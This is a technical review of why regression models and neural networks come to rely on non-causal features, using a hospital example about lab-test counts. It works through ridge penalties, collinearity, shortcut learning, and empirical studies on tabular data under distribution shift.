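An analyst usually chooses λ by testing the formula on held-out cases from the training environment. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the best λ for this test lies in a range where K is positive and still rising, provided that the causal features are uncorrelated with variance 1 and there are enough cases relative to the number of features.

A small penalty reduces the random variation in the weights by an amount proportional to λ, while the systematic error it adds grows only as λ². Some penalty is therefore better than none. The weight on S also grows in proportion to λ at first, so the penalty that improves prediction also adds some reliance on S.

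Their proof that K is still rising at that point uses four quantities, each at least as large as the next: the value of τ at which K stops rising, s, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, and the value of τ beyond which the test error keeps increasing. For the hospital with 100 patients, K stops rising at τ = 0.6, s is 0.36, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.2, and the best penalty is only about 0.005.

For the hospital, the best penalty for the old rule also improves the predictions under the new one. A standard calculation gives the best penalty along each direction as the noise variance divided by n times the squared true weight in that direction. The true weights (1, 0) have a squared component of ½ along both (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the best penalty is 0.25 / (100 × ½) = 0.005 along both, and it stays the same after the cut.

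The penalty shifts the most weight to S when the features are nearly identical. At a correlation of 0.99 with 100 patients, a penalty of 0.005 raises the average weight on S from 0 to 0.17. But it also makes that weight much less variable, and the average error after the cut falls from 0.50 to about 0.42. Without the penalty, the weight on S averages zero only because large positive and negative values cancel across samples.

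*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) proves a more general version of this. If the true weights are random with no preferred direction, the best penalty is positive and does not depend on the covariance of the test inputs. If the true weights are fixed, it can depend on that covariance. It is still not negative when there are fewer features than cases and only the inputs shift, but it can be negative when there are more features than cases. This may be because τ in Bombari and Mondelli's equation is then above zero even when λ is zero, so the weights are shrunk without any penalty, and a negative λ can undo some of that shrinkage.

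### Why a model can act as if penalized without a penalty

Bombari and Mondelli study a simpler model, called random features, to explain why their two-layer neural network relied on non-causal features when trained with almost no penalty. The simpler model multiplies the inputs by a fixed random matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each of the p results. They train only the weights on those p values. The model is over-parameterized, meaning it has more trainable weights than training cases, so many choices of weights fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the choice with the smallest sum of squared weights.

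Their Theorem 2 shows that when p grows somewhat faster than n, and n is proportional to d, this model makes almost the same predictions as linear ridge regression with a penalty of

λ̃ = (2d/n)(μ̃²/μ₁²) + (2d/p)(λ/μ₁²)

Here μ₁ measures the straight-line part of the curved function, and μ̃² measures the size of the rest. The formula also applies to test cases from a different distribution, so it covers what happens after a cut.

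The first term stays positive when λ is zero because the curved part of the function responds almost independently to each training case. In the matrix of similarities between training cases, the curved part adds the same amount to every diagonal entry and almost nothing elsewhere, just as the ridge regression penalty does. The term shrinks as the number of cases per feature grows, so more data would reduce this source of reliance on the non-causal feature.

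In a test of the theorem on simulated Gaussian data with d = 400 and n = 2,000, K was clearly positive at λ = 0 for the tanh function, a common S-shaped curve whose built-in penalty is about 0.05. K was close to zero for a function much closer to a straight line, whose built-in penalty is about 0.005.

The theorem for random features doesn't fully explain the two-layer network, because that network also trains its first layer. The theorem also describes the end of training, whereas the network trained for 1,000 passes through the data, which might have been too few for its reliance on the non-causal feature to fade.

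### Tests on Gaussian data and images

In Bombari and Mondelli's linear regressions on Gaussian data, raising λ through values around 0.1 lowered the test error in the training environment but increased K, which peaked near λ = 1. They saw the same pattern with Color-MNIST, a set of handwritten zeros and ones in which most zeros are blue and most ones are red. K peaked near λ = 10 on that dataset.

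With λ fixed at 1, they varied the Gaussian features. K rose when the non-causal features had a more dominant direction, and fell when the causal features determined less of the non-causal ones. Test error in the training environment moved in the opposite direction to K, because non-causal features that are easy to use improve predictions as long as the correlation lasts.

They tested this on 10,000 photographs of boats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. They treated the central square of each picture as the causal feature and the area around it as the background. Adding random noise to the background made its dominant patterns stand out less, and K fell as the formula predicts. The central square is only a rough stand-in for the object, and the noise may also have hidden real information about boats and trucks that extended beyond the square.

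When backgrounds were swapped between pictures, the prediction error followed K closely, as it did in the Gaussian data. These comparisons change the features but keep the penalty fixed, so they don't show whether raising the penalty from zero to the value that works best in the training environment increases the error out of distribution.

### Fitting a line to a curve

Suppose that small falls in pressure do the kidneys little harm but large ones make them fail quickly, and that the hospital still fits a straight line. In the Gaussian model, the regression puts no weight on the test count, S. The average count among patients with the same C is 0.8C, so the remainder, S − 0.8C, averages zero at every value of C and is uncorrelated with every function of C, including curved ones. Adding S therefore can't improve the fit, even though the straight line describes the kidney damage badly.

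The proof needs only that the average of S given C is linear in C. When that average is curved, S can act as a proxy for the curvature that the formula lacks. Suppose staff order most tests for patients at either extreme of severity, and let

- S = U² − 1 + noise of variance 2
- Y = C + ½(C² − 1) + ε_Y

with C as before. The variance of U² − 1 is 2, so S has variance 4. C and S are now uncorrelated, because a high count is as common among patients with low values of C as among those with high values. But S has a covariance of 1.6 with C² − 1, and therefore of 0.8 with Y. Least squares gives C a weight of 1 and S a weight of 0.8 / 4 = 0.2.

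The variance of Y is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, so the training error is 1.75 − 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.59. If the hospital cuts the link and S keeps its variance of 4, the error rises to 0.75 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.91. A line fitted to C alone would have an error of 0.75 before and after the cut. A formula that also included C² would have an error of 0.25 and give S no weight.

The cut is a covariate shift here, because patients with the same blood pressure have the same expected loss before and after it, whatever their test count. The best weights for a straight-line formula still change, from (1, 0.2) to (1, 0). The example also shows that the two features don't need to be linearly correlated, as long as they depend on each other.

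### How collinearity magnifies a small mistake

Correlated features can make a small error in the model's form much more harmful. In *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019) add a term b(x), never larger than δ in size, to a linear outcome. They prove that, even with unlimited data, this term can shift the least-squares coefficients by as much as 2δ/γ + δ, where γ² is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. When two features are nearly identical, γ is close to zero and the bound becomes very large.

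This happens because least squares approximates b(x) with the available features. If C and S are nearly equal, their difference is small for every patient, so using it to improve the fit requires large, opposite changes in the two weights. These changes have little effect on the predictions while C and S remain nearly equal.

For a hospital example, suppose severity fully determines blood pressure, so that C = U, and let

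- S = U + 0.1(U² − 1) + noise
- Y = C + 0.1(C² − 1) + ε_Y

The curved term in Y has a variance of only 0.02, so leaving it out of a formula based on C alone raises the error from 0.25 to 0.27. The weight on S is 0.02 / (0.02 + v), where v is the variance of the noise in S.

| Noise variance in S | Correlation of C and S | Weight on S | Error before the cut | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.98 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
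| 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.78 |

In the last row, the test count lowers the training error by 0.01 but raises the error after the cut by about 0.5. More data from the old rule would not change this.

The bound from Shen and colleagues is a worst case over every possible b(x), including terms that depend on S, so it doesn't mean that highly correlated features always cause trouble. In the Gaussian model, for example, a curved effect of C puts no weight on S as long as the correlation is below 1.

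Their simulation is harder to interpret. With ten features in correlated pairs and noise of variance 1, least squares had an average root mean squared error across several test environments of 1.17 when the training correlation was 0.5, and 1.48 when it was 0.9. But their b(x) is a weighted sum of the features, which a linear formula can fit exactly. If its weights had stayed the same between training and test, least squares would have had an error close to 1 in every test environment. The weights must have changed, so the rise in error reflects a changed relationship as well as collinearity.

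They also predicted house prices in King County, Washington, from 16 features. They trained on houses built between 1900 and 1919 and tested on six building periods up to 2015. Errors grew with the distance from the training period, and least squares did worst of the methods they compared. This fits their argument, but buyers may also value the features of old and new houses differently.

### When a straight line is safer

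A more flexible model is not always safer, even though the wrong form can create reliance on the non-causal feature. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) examine when it isn't in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*. They split the average outcome given the inputs into a linear part, which is the same in the training and test environments, and a curved part, which is g_s in training and g_t in the test. The curved parts are uncorrelated with every linear function of the inputs, and the inputs have the same distribution in both environments.

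A linear predictor misses g_t in the test environment. A flexible predictor has learned g_s, so it misses g_t − g_s. Writing ‖g‖² for the average of g² and ⟨g_s, g_t⟩ for the average of the product, we can subtract the linear predictor's error from the flexible one's:

‖g_t − g_s‖² − ‖g_t‖² = ‖g_s‖² − 2⟨g_s, g_t⟩

The linear predictor is therefore better when ⟨g_s, g_t⟩ / ‖g_s‖² is below ½, for example when the curve keeps its shape but loses more than half its height. With limited data, the flexible model usually also has a larger estimation error, which raises the threshold above ½.

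Lin and colleagues explain that such a change can come from an unrecorded cause of the outcome, like those behind the concept shifts in the previous section. This doesn't apply if a hospital records C exactly and severity acts only through C. The curved effect of C is then stable, and a flexible model that fits it has an error of 0.25. The straight line in C and S has an error of 0.59 before the cut and 0.91 after it.

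A linear model also gives no protection when the unstable relationship is linear, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. The test-count predictor was a straight line, and its error tripled. The result also depends on the input distribution staying the same, because the best line through a stable curve can change when the inputs shift.

### Training time in neural networks

The gradient-descent formula suggests that more training should remove reliance on S at any correlation below 1, but more slowly as the correlation approaches 1. Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026), in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, found this pattern in small neural networks that predict a sound from a video. In their simulated data, the sound depended on the distance to the source and on which of eight events occurred, such as a cup hitting the floor. The video also had one of eight appearances, which did not affect the sound.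 In training, the appearance matched the event with probability ρ and was random otherwise. In the test, it was always random.

The table gives the mean squared error on the test data.

| Training steps | ρ = 0.80 | ρ = 0.90 | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.99 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.0033 | 0.0049 | 0.0099 | 0.0519 | 0.1046 |
| 1,500 | 0.0018 | 0.0021 | 0.0028 | 0.0216 | 0.1131 |
| 6,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | 0.1320 |

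At ρ = 0.99, fewer than 1% of the training videos had a mismatched appearance. They were enough to remove nearly all of the failure, but only after 6,000 steps. At ρ = 1 the error grew with training, whereas the linear formula predicts that the weight on S levels off at ½ and the error after the cut falls to 0.75.

Enlarging the network from 2,700 to 1.1 million parameters left the test error at ρ = 1 between 0.17 and 0.18. But the error at ρ = 1 fell from 0.263 to 0.0027 when Xu and colleagues made the event easier to see, by strengthening its signal in the video from 0.2 to 4 while keeping the appearance signal at 1.

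A linear model trained by gradient descent similarly relies mostly on whichever feature has the larger scale. When the two features are perfectly correlated, multiplying the recorded values of C by a factor g gives S a final weight of 1/(1 + g²), which is 0.96 for g = 0.2 and 0.06 for g = 4.

Xu and colleagues also used moving handwritten digits, where the direction of motion determined the sound and colour always matched the direction in training. After they randomized the colours, the network identified the right sound in every test case when the motion was large and clear, but in 21% of cases when it was small and noisy. Guessing would have given 12.5%. All of these correlations are artificial. The researchers also edited the colours of real videos for an existing video-to-audio model. The sounds changed a great deal, but random noise of the same size changed them about as much, so the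 researchers could not attribute the changes to reliance on colour.

In neural networks, unlike in the hospital's ridge regression, a moderate penalty can reduce reliance on the non-causal feature. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with an added shortcut that matched the label with a strength of 0.95, using seven levels of weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training. Accuracy on images without the shortcut was highest, at about 58%, for intermediate levels. With weak decay the networks kept relying on the shortcut, and with strong decay they learned little. But when the shortcut matched the label perfectly, accuracy on images without it was 10.2%, about what guessing gives with ten classes.

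### A network that learns the shortcut first

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a nonlinear network can rely on a non-causal feature even when the causal features determine the label exactly. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either 1 or −1. The label depends only on whether the first two numbers differ (the XOR function). The third number has no effect on the label but usually equals it, and the rest are random. The network has two layers and is trained by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a fresh batch of examples.

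The third number, the shortcut, is correlated with the label by itself, but neither of the first two is, so the network has to learn how they combine (the XOR pattern). Early in training, the weights for both the shortcut and the XOR pattern grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a head start that increases with d. Once the shortcut is strong, the network classifies most examples correctly and with confidence, so they contribute very little to later steps, which suppresses the growth of the XOR pattern.

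The theorem is about a network trained for the number of steps that would be enough to learn XOR without the shortcut. As d grows, the network's accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and to 0% on examples where it disagrees. The theorem doesn't rule out that the network learns XOR later. The proof requires the share of disagreeing examples to shrink faster than 1/log d, so it covers only nearly perfect correlations.

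For a fixed share q of disagreeing examples, they analyse a simplified model of a single neuron. Once the shortcut has stabilized, the XOR pattern grows exponentially at a rate of

2q(1 − q) log((1 − q)/q)

This is about 0.40 when 10% of examples disagree and 0.014 when 0.1% do, so networks learn XOR roughly 29 times more slowly in the second case. In their simulations with d = 100, networks learned XOR when the share of disagreeing examples was large enough, and eventually classified both kinds of example correctly. Even then, the networks kept the shortcut, with some neurons specializing in XOR and others in the third number.

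## Which changes at test time do harm, and when the non-causal feature helps

Noisy measurements, missing causes, penalties and short training can each make a formula rely on the test count, S. The harm depends on what changes between training and use. Under Premise 3, the link from severity to testing disappears, which is an extreme case. A real rule change might only weaken it. A hospital can also start to receive sicker patients while its testing rule stays the same.

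Whether a change does harm also depends on what the test error is compared with. Premise 4 compares it with the training error. But a hospital deciding whether to use the count needs to know whether a formula without the count would have a lower test error. The count can be worth using even when the error is higher than it was in training.

### How much of the correlation has to survive

Let r now be the correlation between C and S in the test environment, and suppose that S keeps its variance of 1. In training r was 0.8, and after a cut it is 0. The error of the test-count predictor, 0.8S, is

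1.25 − 2 × 0.8r + 0.64 = 1.89 − 1.6r

This error is above the training error of 0.61 whenever r is below 0.8, so any weakening of the correlation makes premise 4 true. But the test-count predictor still beats predicting the average loss for everyone, which has an error of 1.25, as long as r is above 0.4. That threshold is always half the training correlation ρ, because the weight on S is also ρ and the error is Var(Y) − 2ρr + ρ², which is below Var(Y) when r is above ρ/2.

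The count S improves predictions less when the hospital also has a noisy record of blood pressure, so a smaller loss of correlation cancels its benefit. The formula with weights of 0.5 on the recorded fall and 0.4 on S has an error of 0.75 − 0.4r. The recorded fall alone has an error of about 0.51, so using S helps only while r is above about 0.59. When blood pressure is recorded exactly but severity also harms the kidneys directly, the error is about 0.85 − 0.62r with S and 0.45 without it, so S helps only while r is above about 0.66.

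The correlation can also change sign. Suppose the sickest patients get a continuous monitor, and staff now order most lactate tests for the mild cases. At r = −0.8 the test-count predictor has an error of 3.17, and the formula with noisy blood pressure has an error of 1.07.

Each of these errors is linear in r, so a hospital that considers several possible futures needs only the average r to calculate the average error. If the link will either survive intact or disappear, the test-count predictor is worth using, on average, when the chance that the link disappears is below 50%. The limit is about 26% with noisy blood pressure, and about 18% with exact blood pressure and direct harm.

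The thresholds assume that the variance of S stays the same, which matters more than it might seem. In general the error of the test-count predictor is

1.25 − 1.6 Cov(C, S) + 0.64 Var(S)

If staff respond half as strongly to severity and nothing else about their ordering changes, the covariance and the variance both fall to 0.4, and the error is 0.87. The predictor beats predicting the average until staff respond only about a tenth as strongly as before. A stronger response can also do harm. If staff respond two and a half times as strongly, the correlation between C and S rises to 0.88, but the error is 1.38 because the counts vary far more than those used to fit the weight.

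### Sicker patients, same links

Now suppose the testing rule stays the same but the average severity of new patients rises by δ standard deviations. Take the hospital where severity also harms the kidneys directly, so that Y = C + U + ε_Y. The average loss of kidney function rises by 1.89δ. The formula 1.50C + 0.50S predicts a rise of 1.78δ, since both features increase with severity, and so it falls short by δ/9. The formula 1.89C falls short by δ/5. Their errors are

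- With S: 0.36 + δ²/81
- Without S: 0.45 + δ²/25

When patients become much sicker (δ = 3), the error is about 0.47 with the test count in the formula and 0.81 without it. Blood pressure and the test count are both imperfect indicators of severity, so a formula that uses both picks up more of the increase than a formula that uses only one. The weight of 0.50 on the count lowers the error by 0.34 in this case, but the same weight raises it by 0.40 if the hospital cuts the link.

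The table gives the errors for all three versions of the hospital. In the first four rows, severity harms the kidneys only by lowering blood pressure, and in the last two it also harms them directly.

| Inputs | Training | Link cut | Link reversed | Average severity up by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S only | 0.61 | 1.89 | 3.17 | 0.90 |
| None (predict the average) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 8.45 |
| Noisy C, and S | 0.43 | 0.75 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
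| Noisy C | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| Exact C, and S | 0.36 | 0.85 | 1.35 | 0.47 |
| Exact C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

The two changes can also happen at the same time, for example in an epidemic that fills the wards and overwhelms the laboratory. If severity rises by 3 and the link is gone, the formula with exact C and S has an error of about 3.63, because the count no longer contributes its share of the predicted increase. The formula with C alone still has an error of 0.81.

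### How noisy a proxy has to become

Zuo and Wang work out exactly when a proxy stops being useful in their example with one hidden cause, H, and one recorded cause, C. The outcome is Y = H + C + noise, and the proxy is S = H − C + noise. Unlike the test count, S depends directly on C and doesn't share a cause with it, but it carries information about a missing cause in the same way.

They compare a formula that uses only C with one that uses both inputs, each fitted to pooled data from several environments. Let β be the weight on the proxy in the second formula. In a new environment, let m be the distance between the average of H and its training average, q the variance of the proxy's own noise, and σ² the variance of the outcome's noise. The errors are

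- C only: 1 + m² + σ²
- C and S: (1 − β)²(1 + m²) + β²q + σ²

Subtracting one from the other, we find that the proxy hurts exactly when

q > (2/β − 1)(1 + m²)

If no training environment was disturbed, q is 1 in training and β is ½. Leaving the proxy out is then better only if the variance of the proxy's noise exceeds 3, or 30 if the average of H has also moved by three standard deviations. A change in the hidden cause therefore never makes the proxy harmful in this example. Extra variation in C doesn't affect the comparison, because the second formula estimates H from S + C, and C cancels out of that sum.

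In their simulation, Zuo and Wang shifted the mean of H by up to 4, or added noise with a standard deviation of up to 4 to either C or S. They trained on 20 environments of each type, with 100 observations in each, and tested on 60 new ones. The mean squared error, averaged over 1,000 repetitions, was 3.38 with C only and 2.29 with both inputs. The formula with C only did better when the noise added to S was large. The crossover is at a standard deviation of about 2, according to the equations above.

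An average over these 60 environments depends on how many of each kind of change they include. A third of them shifted H, which favours the proxy, and only a third disturbed the proxy itself. Adding noise to the proxy also does less harm than cutting its link to H, because the noisy proxy still follows H.

### Choosing features from unlabelled inputs

A hospital could get the benefit of a proxy without most of the risk if it could tell which kind of change had happened. It usually has the new patients' readings before it knows their outcomes. Zuo and Wang propose a method, environment-adaptive covariate selection, that uses these unlabelled inputs:

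1. Fit one predictor for each subset of the features, using the pooled training data.
2. Summarize the inputs in each training environment, for example by their standard deviations and correlations.
3. Record each predictor's error in each training environment, and learn a rule that picks a subset from the summary.
4. In a new environment, compute the summary and use the subset that the rule picks.

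In the simulation, the rule was a small decision tree, and the method's average error was 2.11. The error was almost the same, 2.10, when the training disturbances reached only half the size of those in the test, because the rule has to learn only when to drop the proxy. With no disturbances in training, the rule had no examples of a bad proxy, and the error rose to 2.42, the same as always keeping the proxy. With five training environments per type and outcome noise ten times as large in training, the method did worse than always keeping the proxy, with an error of 2.80 compared with 2.49.

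A more basic limit is that different changes can have the same effect on the input distribution. Adding noise to H or the same amount of noise to S increases the variance of S and leaves the rest of the input distribution unchanged. But noise in H makes the proxy more informative about the outcome, because more of the proxy's variation then comes from H, while noise in S makes it less informative. Zuo and Wang point out that no rule based on unlabelled inputs can choose correctly in both cases. The same is true of a change in the average of H and an equal change in the average of S.

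This problem is worst for the hospital that records only S. If a new rule assigns the old test counts to patients at random, the distribution of S stays the same, so the hospital can't tell from its inputs that the counts no longer indicate how sick patients are. If the counts go up, it can't tell whether its patients are sicker or its staff are ordering tests more freely. Recording blood pressure, even noisily, helps in both cases. Random assignment would remove the correlation between blood pressure and the test count. Sicker patients would shift the averages of both, while freer ordering would shift only the average count.

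The method's gains on real data were modest. Zuo and Wang predicted hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from four weather variables, treating each of 730 days as an environment. The method's mean squared error was 33.78, compared with 35.08 for least squares on all four variables. Invariant causal prediction, which keeps only features whose relationship with the outcome is the same in every training environment, found no acceptable set of features, so it predicted the average and had an error of 47.44. A more flexible method that let every coefficient depend on the day's weather summary had the lowest error, 30.37.

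They also predicted log income from census records, with the US states and Puerto Rico as 51 environments. The error was 0.614 with adaptive selection and 0.617 with least squares, a difference much smaller than the variation between groups of states. The more flexible method was about as good when it learned its own summary of each state, but its error was 1.18 with a fixed summary. Most of that error came from Alaska, whose summary was far outside the range of those for the training states. Choosing among fixed predictors avoids this kind of extrapolation.

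### The sense in which causal predictors are safest

The usual theoretical argument for leaving out non-causal features is a worst-case result. If interventions on the features can be arbitrarily large but leave the equation for Y unchanged, the predictor that uses the causes of Y with their causal coefficients has the lowest maximum error of any predictor over the distributions those interventions can produce. According to Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), this requires that the recorded features include every direct cause of Y and that the test environment differ from training only through interventions on the features.

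A short calculation shows why the result holds in the hospital with exact blood pressure and no direct harm from severity. If someone sets C to c and S to s for every patient, a linear formula has an error of

0.25 + ((1 − w_C)c − w_S s)²

With weights of 1 on C and 0 on S, the error is 0.25 for any c and s. With any other weights, someone could make the error as large as they like by choosing c and s. Least squares already finds the weights (1, 0) in this hospital, so protecting against these changes doesn't increase the error there.

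When severity also harms the kidneys directly, the causal coefficient's error stays at 1.25 whatever value a treatment sets, but least squares had an error of only 0.36 in training. An influx of sicker patients can still raise the causal coefficient's error, because the hospital doesn't record every cause of Y.

Most future changes are limited in size, and the best formula depends on that limit. Suppose the changes can shift every patient's fall in pressure by one fixed amount and every patient's test count by another, each by up to L standard deviations in either direction. The table gives the largest error each formula can then have.

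| Formula | L = 0.5 | L = 0.8 | L = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50C + 0.50S | 0.61 | 0.99 | 2.58 |
| 1.89C | 0.65 | 0.96 | 2.25 |
| C, the causal coefficient | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Of the three formulas, the one that uses both features has the lowest worst-case error for changes of up to about 0.69. Between 0.69 and 1, the least-squares formula with C alone has the lowest, and above 1 the causal coefficient does. Anchor regression gives a compromise suited to a chosen limit on the size of the change. In similar simulations, Nastl and Hardt also found that causal features performed better only after a strong shift.

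### Sixteen tasks with real data

Nastl and Hardt tested whether real changes are large enough, and of the right kind, to favour causal predictors. They used 16 classification tasks with tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data for each task were split into domains (their word for environments), such as racial groups in the diabetes task.

For each task, they sorted the features using published research and expert advice. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. A wider "arguably causal" set added features that plausibly affect the outcome, including some that the outcome might also affect. For diabetes, the causal set had four of the 25 features: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet went into the wider set because a diagnosis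 also leads people to change how they live. High blood pressure was in neither set because diabetes raises the risk of it.

They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison, using boosted trees, neural networks and methods designed for new domains. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy both inside and outside the training domains, up to the margin of error. The wider causal set also did at least as well as the strict one. Accuracy fell less outside the training domains for models with all the features than for models with the strict set, and the difference was clear in seven tasks. In five tasks they could identify features that the outcome affects, and adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five.

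Given these results, analysts working with such data should not expect to gain by keeping only known causes. We learn less from them about a single feature like the test count, because the strict sets left out so many features. Nastl and Hardt classed five of the 7,491 features in the two tasks based on intensive-care records as causal. In seven of the 16 tasks, models with the strict set did little more than predict the more common label. The strict sets probably leave out real causes too, as Nastl and Hardt acknowledge, and the worst-case theorem doesn't apply to a set with missing causes.

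One of their robustness checks comes closer to the hospital's decision. They added one more feature at a time to the arguably causal set, and accuracy in new domains stayed about the same or improved. They also tried 500 random subsets of the features in each task. Only a few did significantly better than the full set, all in a task called ASSISTments, where the model predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly. Those subsets all left out the skill that the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause of the outcome, so this exception doesn't favour causal predictors either.

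Nastl and Hardt offer a simple reason why using all the features might work best. If the domains are positive reweightings of one another, the best possible classifier in one is also the best in the others. This is true when the weights depend only on the inputs, that is, under covariate shift. Dropping features then doesn't improve predictions, given enough data and a flexible model.

### Hidden confounders as an explanation

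Reddy and colleagues give a different explanation. In their model, a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that affects both the inputs and the outcome, is distributed differently in each environment, and nothing else changes. Non-causal features that depend on the confounder therefore help to identify how an environment differs from the others. The hospital with sicker patients is an example of this shift, and adding the test count there lowered the error from 0.81 to 0.47. In Reddy and colleagues' simulations with this structure, the error fell as they added more proxies for the confounder.

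In the model, the links from the hidden variable to the proxies are fixed. The model can therefore explain why non-causal features help, but it cannot represent the change in those links that makes these features harmful.

Reddy and colleagues tested the explanation on eight of the datasets that Nastl and Hardt had used, with the same three nested sets of features. They compared five methods: XGBoost and a multilayer perceptron (a standard neural network), which minimize the average error; Group DRO, which minimizes the error in the worst-off group; VREX, which penalizes differences in error between environments; and invariant risk minimization. The table gives average accuracy outside the training domains, in percent, from the first version of the paper.

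| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREX | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues give the same accuracies in *When Shifts Happen*, their slides for the 2026 conference presentation. Every method did better with the wider causal set than with the strict one. Going from the wider set to all the features, which adds the clearly non-causal ones, raised accuracy for only two of the five methods and lowered it slightly for the other three. XGBoost, the most accurate method, gained 6.8 percentage points from the first step and 0.3 from the second. Most of the benefit therefore came from features that may well be causes. The accuracies are averages over five random choices of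 each method's settings, so small differences between columns may not mean much.

The evidence that hidden confounders are responsible is weaker. Reddy and colleagues estimated four kinds of shift in each dataset using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. One of these, concept shift, is the information the environment gives about the outcome once the inputs are known. It can't exceed one bit, because the outcomes in these tasks have two possible values, but seven of the eight estimates in the first version of the paper are between 1.88 and 2.13.

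The other three estimates provide a check. The information that the environment gives about the inputs and the outcome together can be split up in two ways, so

label shift + conditional covariate shift = covariate shift + concept shift

Label shift here means how much information the environment gives about the outcome, and covariate shift means how much it gives about the inputs. Conditional covariate shift means how much it gives about the inputs once the outcome is known.

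| Dataset | Concept shift as reported | Concept shift implied by the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | 2.03 | 0.08 |
| Food stamps | 2.12 | 0.05 |
| Income | 2.06 | 0.10 |
| Public health coverage | 1.95 | 0.42 |
| Unemployment | 2.01 | 0.02 |
| Diabetes | 2.13 | 0.06 |
| Hypertension | 1.88 | 0.24 |
| ASSISTments | 0.37 | 0.25 |

If the other three estimates are about right, concept shift is small in most of these datasets. Even an accurate positive estimate would not show that a hidden confounder caused the shift, because other changes can cause it too. For example, a change in the eligibility rules for food stamps would change the outcome for households with the same records. Reddy and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to list possible confounders.

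Their main theorem is also not true in general. It equates the information a prediction gives about the outcome with the information the inputs give within environments, minus whatever the prediction fails to use. But a prediction is calculated from the inputs, so what it gives and what it fails to use always add up to the information the inputs give in the pooled data. The theorem can therefore hold only if the inputs are exactly as informative within environments as across them. Suppose one hospital treats only mild infections and another only severe ones. In the pooled data, blood pressure reveals which hospital a patient is in, and therefore a lot about the likely kidney loss. Within either hospital, it reveals less. This example fits the theorem's causal graph.

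The experiments don't depend on the theorem, and the basic idea still holds in the linear model, where a shift in severity makes the test count a more valuable feature. In *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026) also attribute distribution changes in real tabular data to hidden confounding, and investigate why boosting methods such as XGBoost handle them better.

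### Whether the benchmarks contain the harmful change

According to Zuo and Wang's summary, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue that many benchmarks favour ordinary training because their shifts don't disrupt the spurious correlations it exploits. In terms of the hospital example, r stays above the break-even value in these datasets, so a comparison on them can't show what would happen after a cut.

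This objection is compatible with the hidden-confounder explanation, since the links stay intact in both. The linear model suggests a way to tell them apart. If the links and the distribution of severity both stay the same, the test count lowers the error by the same amount in the new environment as in the old one, 0.09 in the hospital with exact blood pressure and direct harm. If average severity rises by 3, the reduction grows to 0.34, so the formula without the count loses more accuracy than the formula with it. Nastl and Hardt found this second pattern in seven tasks, where accuracy fell clearly less with all the features than with the strict causal set. That is some evidence for shifting causes, though a strict set that misses important causes would also lose accuracy under many other changes.

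The results still matter in practice despite the objection. The datasets use real domains, such as racial groups and US states, and a hospital that expects a change of that kind has good reason to use all its features. A new testing rule is different because it directly changes how the data come to be recorded. Nastl and Hardt themselves name two tasks where earlier research suggests that causal methods could help: predicting deaths from pneumonia among patients treated outside the hospital, and predicting deaths in hospital when the clinical information system changes.

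## Detecting and preventing the failure

A hospital that has only its old records can't tell whether its formula will fail after the new testing rule. The hospital with unreliable cuffs, for example, records M, a noisy measurement of the fall in blood pressure, and S, the test count. Least squares gives 0.5M + 0.4S, with a training error of 0.43, but at least two different models of the patients produce exactly these records.

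In the noisy-cuff model, the kidneys respond only to the true fall in pressure, and S helps because the cuffs are inaccurate. In the harmful-test model, the cuffs are accurate, but drawing so much blood does some damage of its own, for example by causing anaemia:

Y = 0.5M + 0.4S + noise of variance 0.43

Severity drives both M and S in either model, with the same variances and the same covariance of 0.8. The harmful-test model then gives

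- Cov(M, Y) = 0.5 × 1.36 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1
- Cov(S, Y) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8
- Var(Y) = 0.34 + 0.16 + 0.32 + 0.43 = 1.25

The noisy-cuff model gives these same values. Because the variables are Gaussian, the two models give the same joint distribution of the recorded variables, and no amount of data from the old patients can distinguish them. Their predictions differ when the link from severity to testing disappears.

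| Formula | Training error | After the cut, noisy cuffs | After the cut, harmful tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5M + 0.4S | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 0.74M | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Dropping the test count as a precaution isn't safe either. If the cuffs are noisy, keeping it adds about 0.24 to the error after the cut, but if the tests are harmful, dropping it adds the same amount.

Any joint Gaussian distribution of features and outcome fits a model with no confounding, as Janzing and Schölkopf (2017) point out in *Detecting confounding in multivariate linear models via spectral analysis*. To build that model, we simply treat the least-squares coefficients as causal effects.

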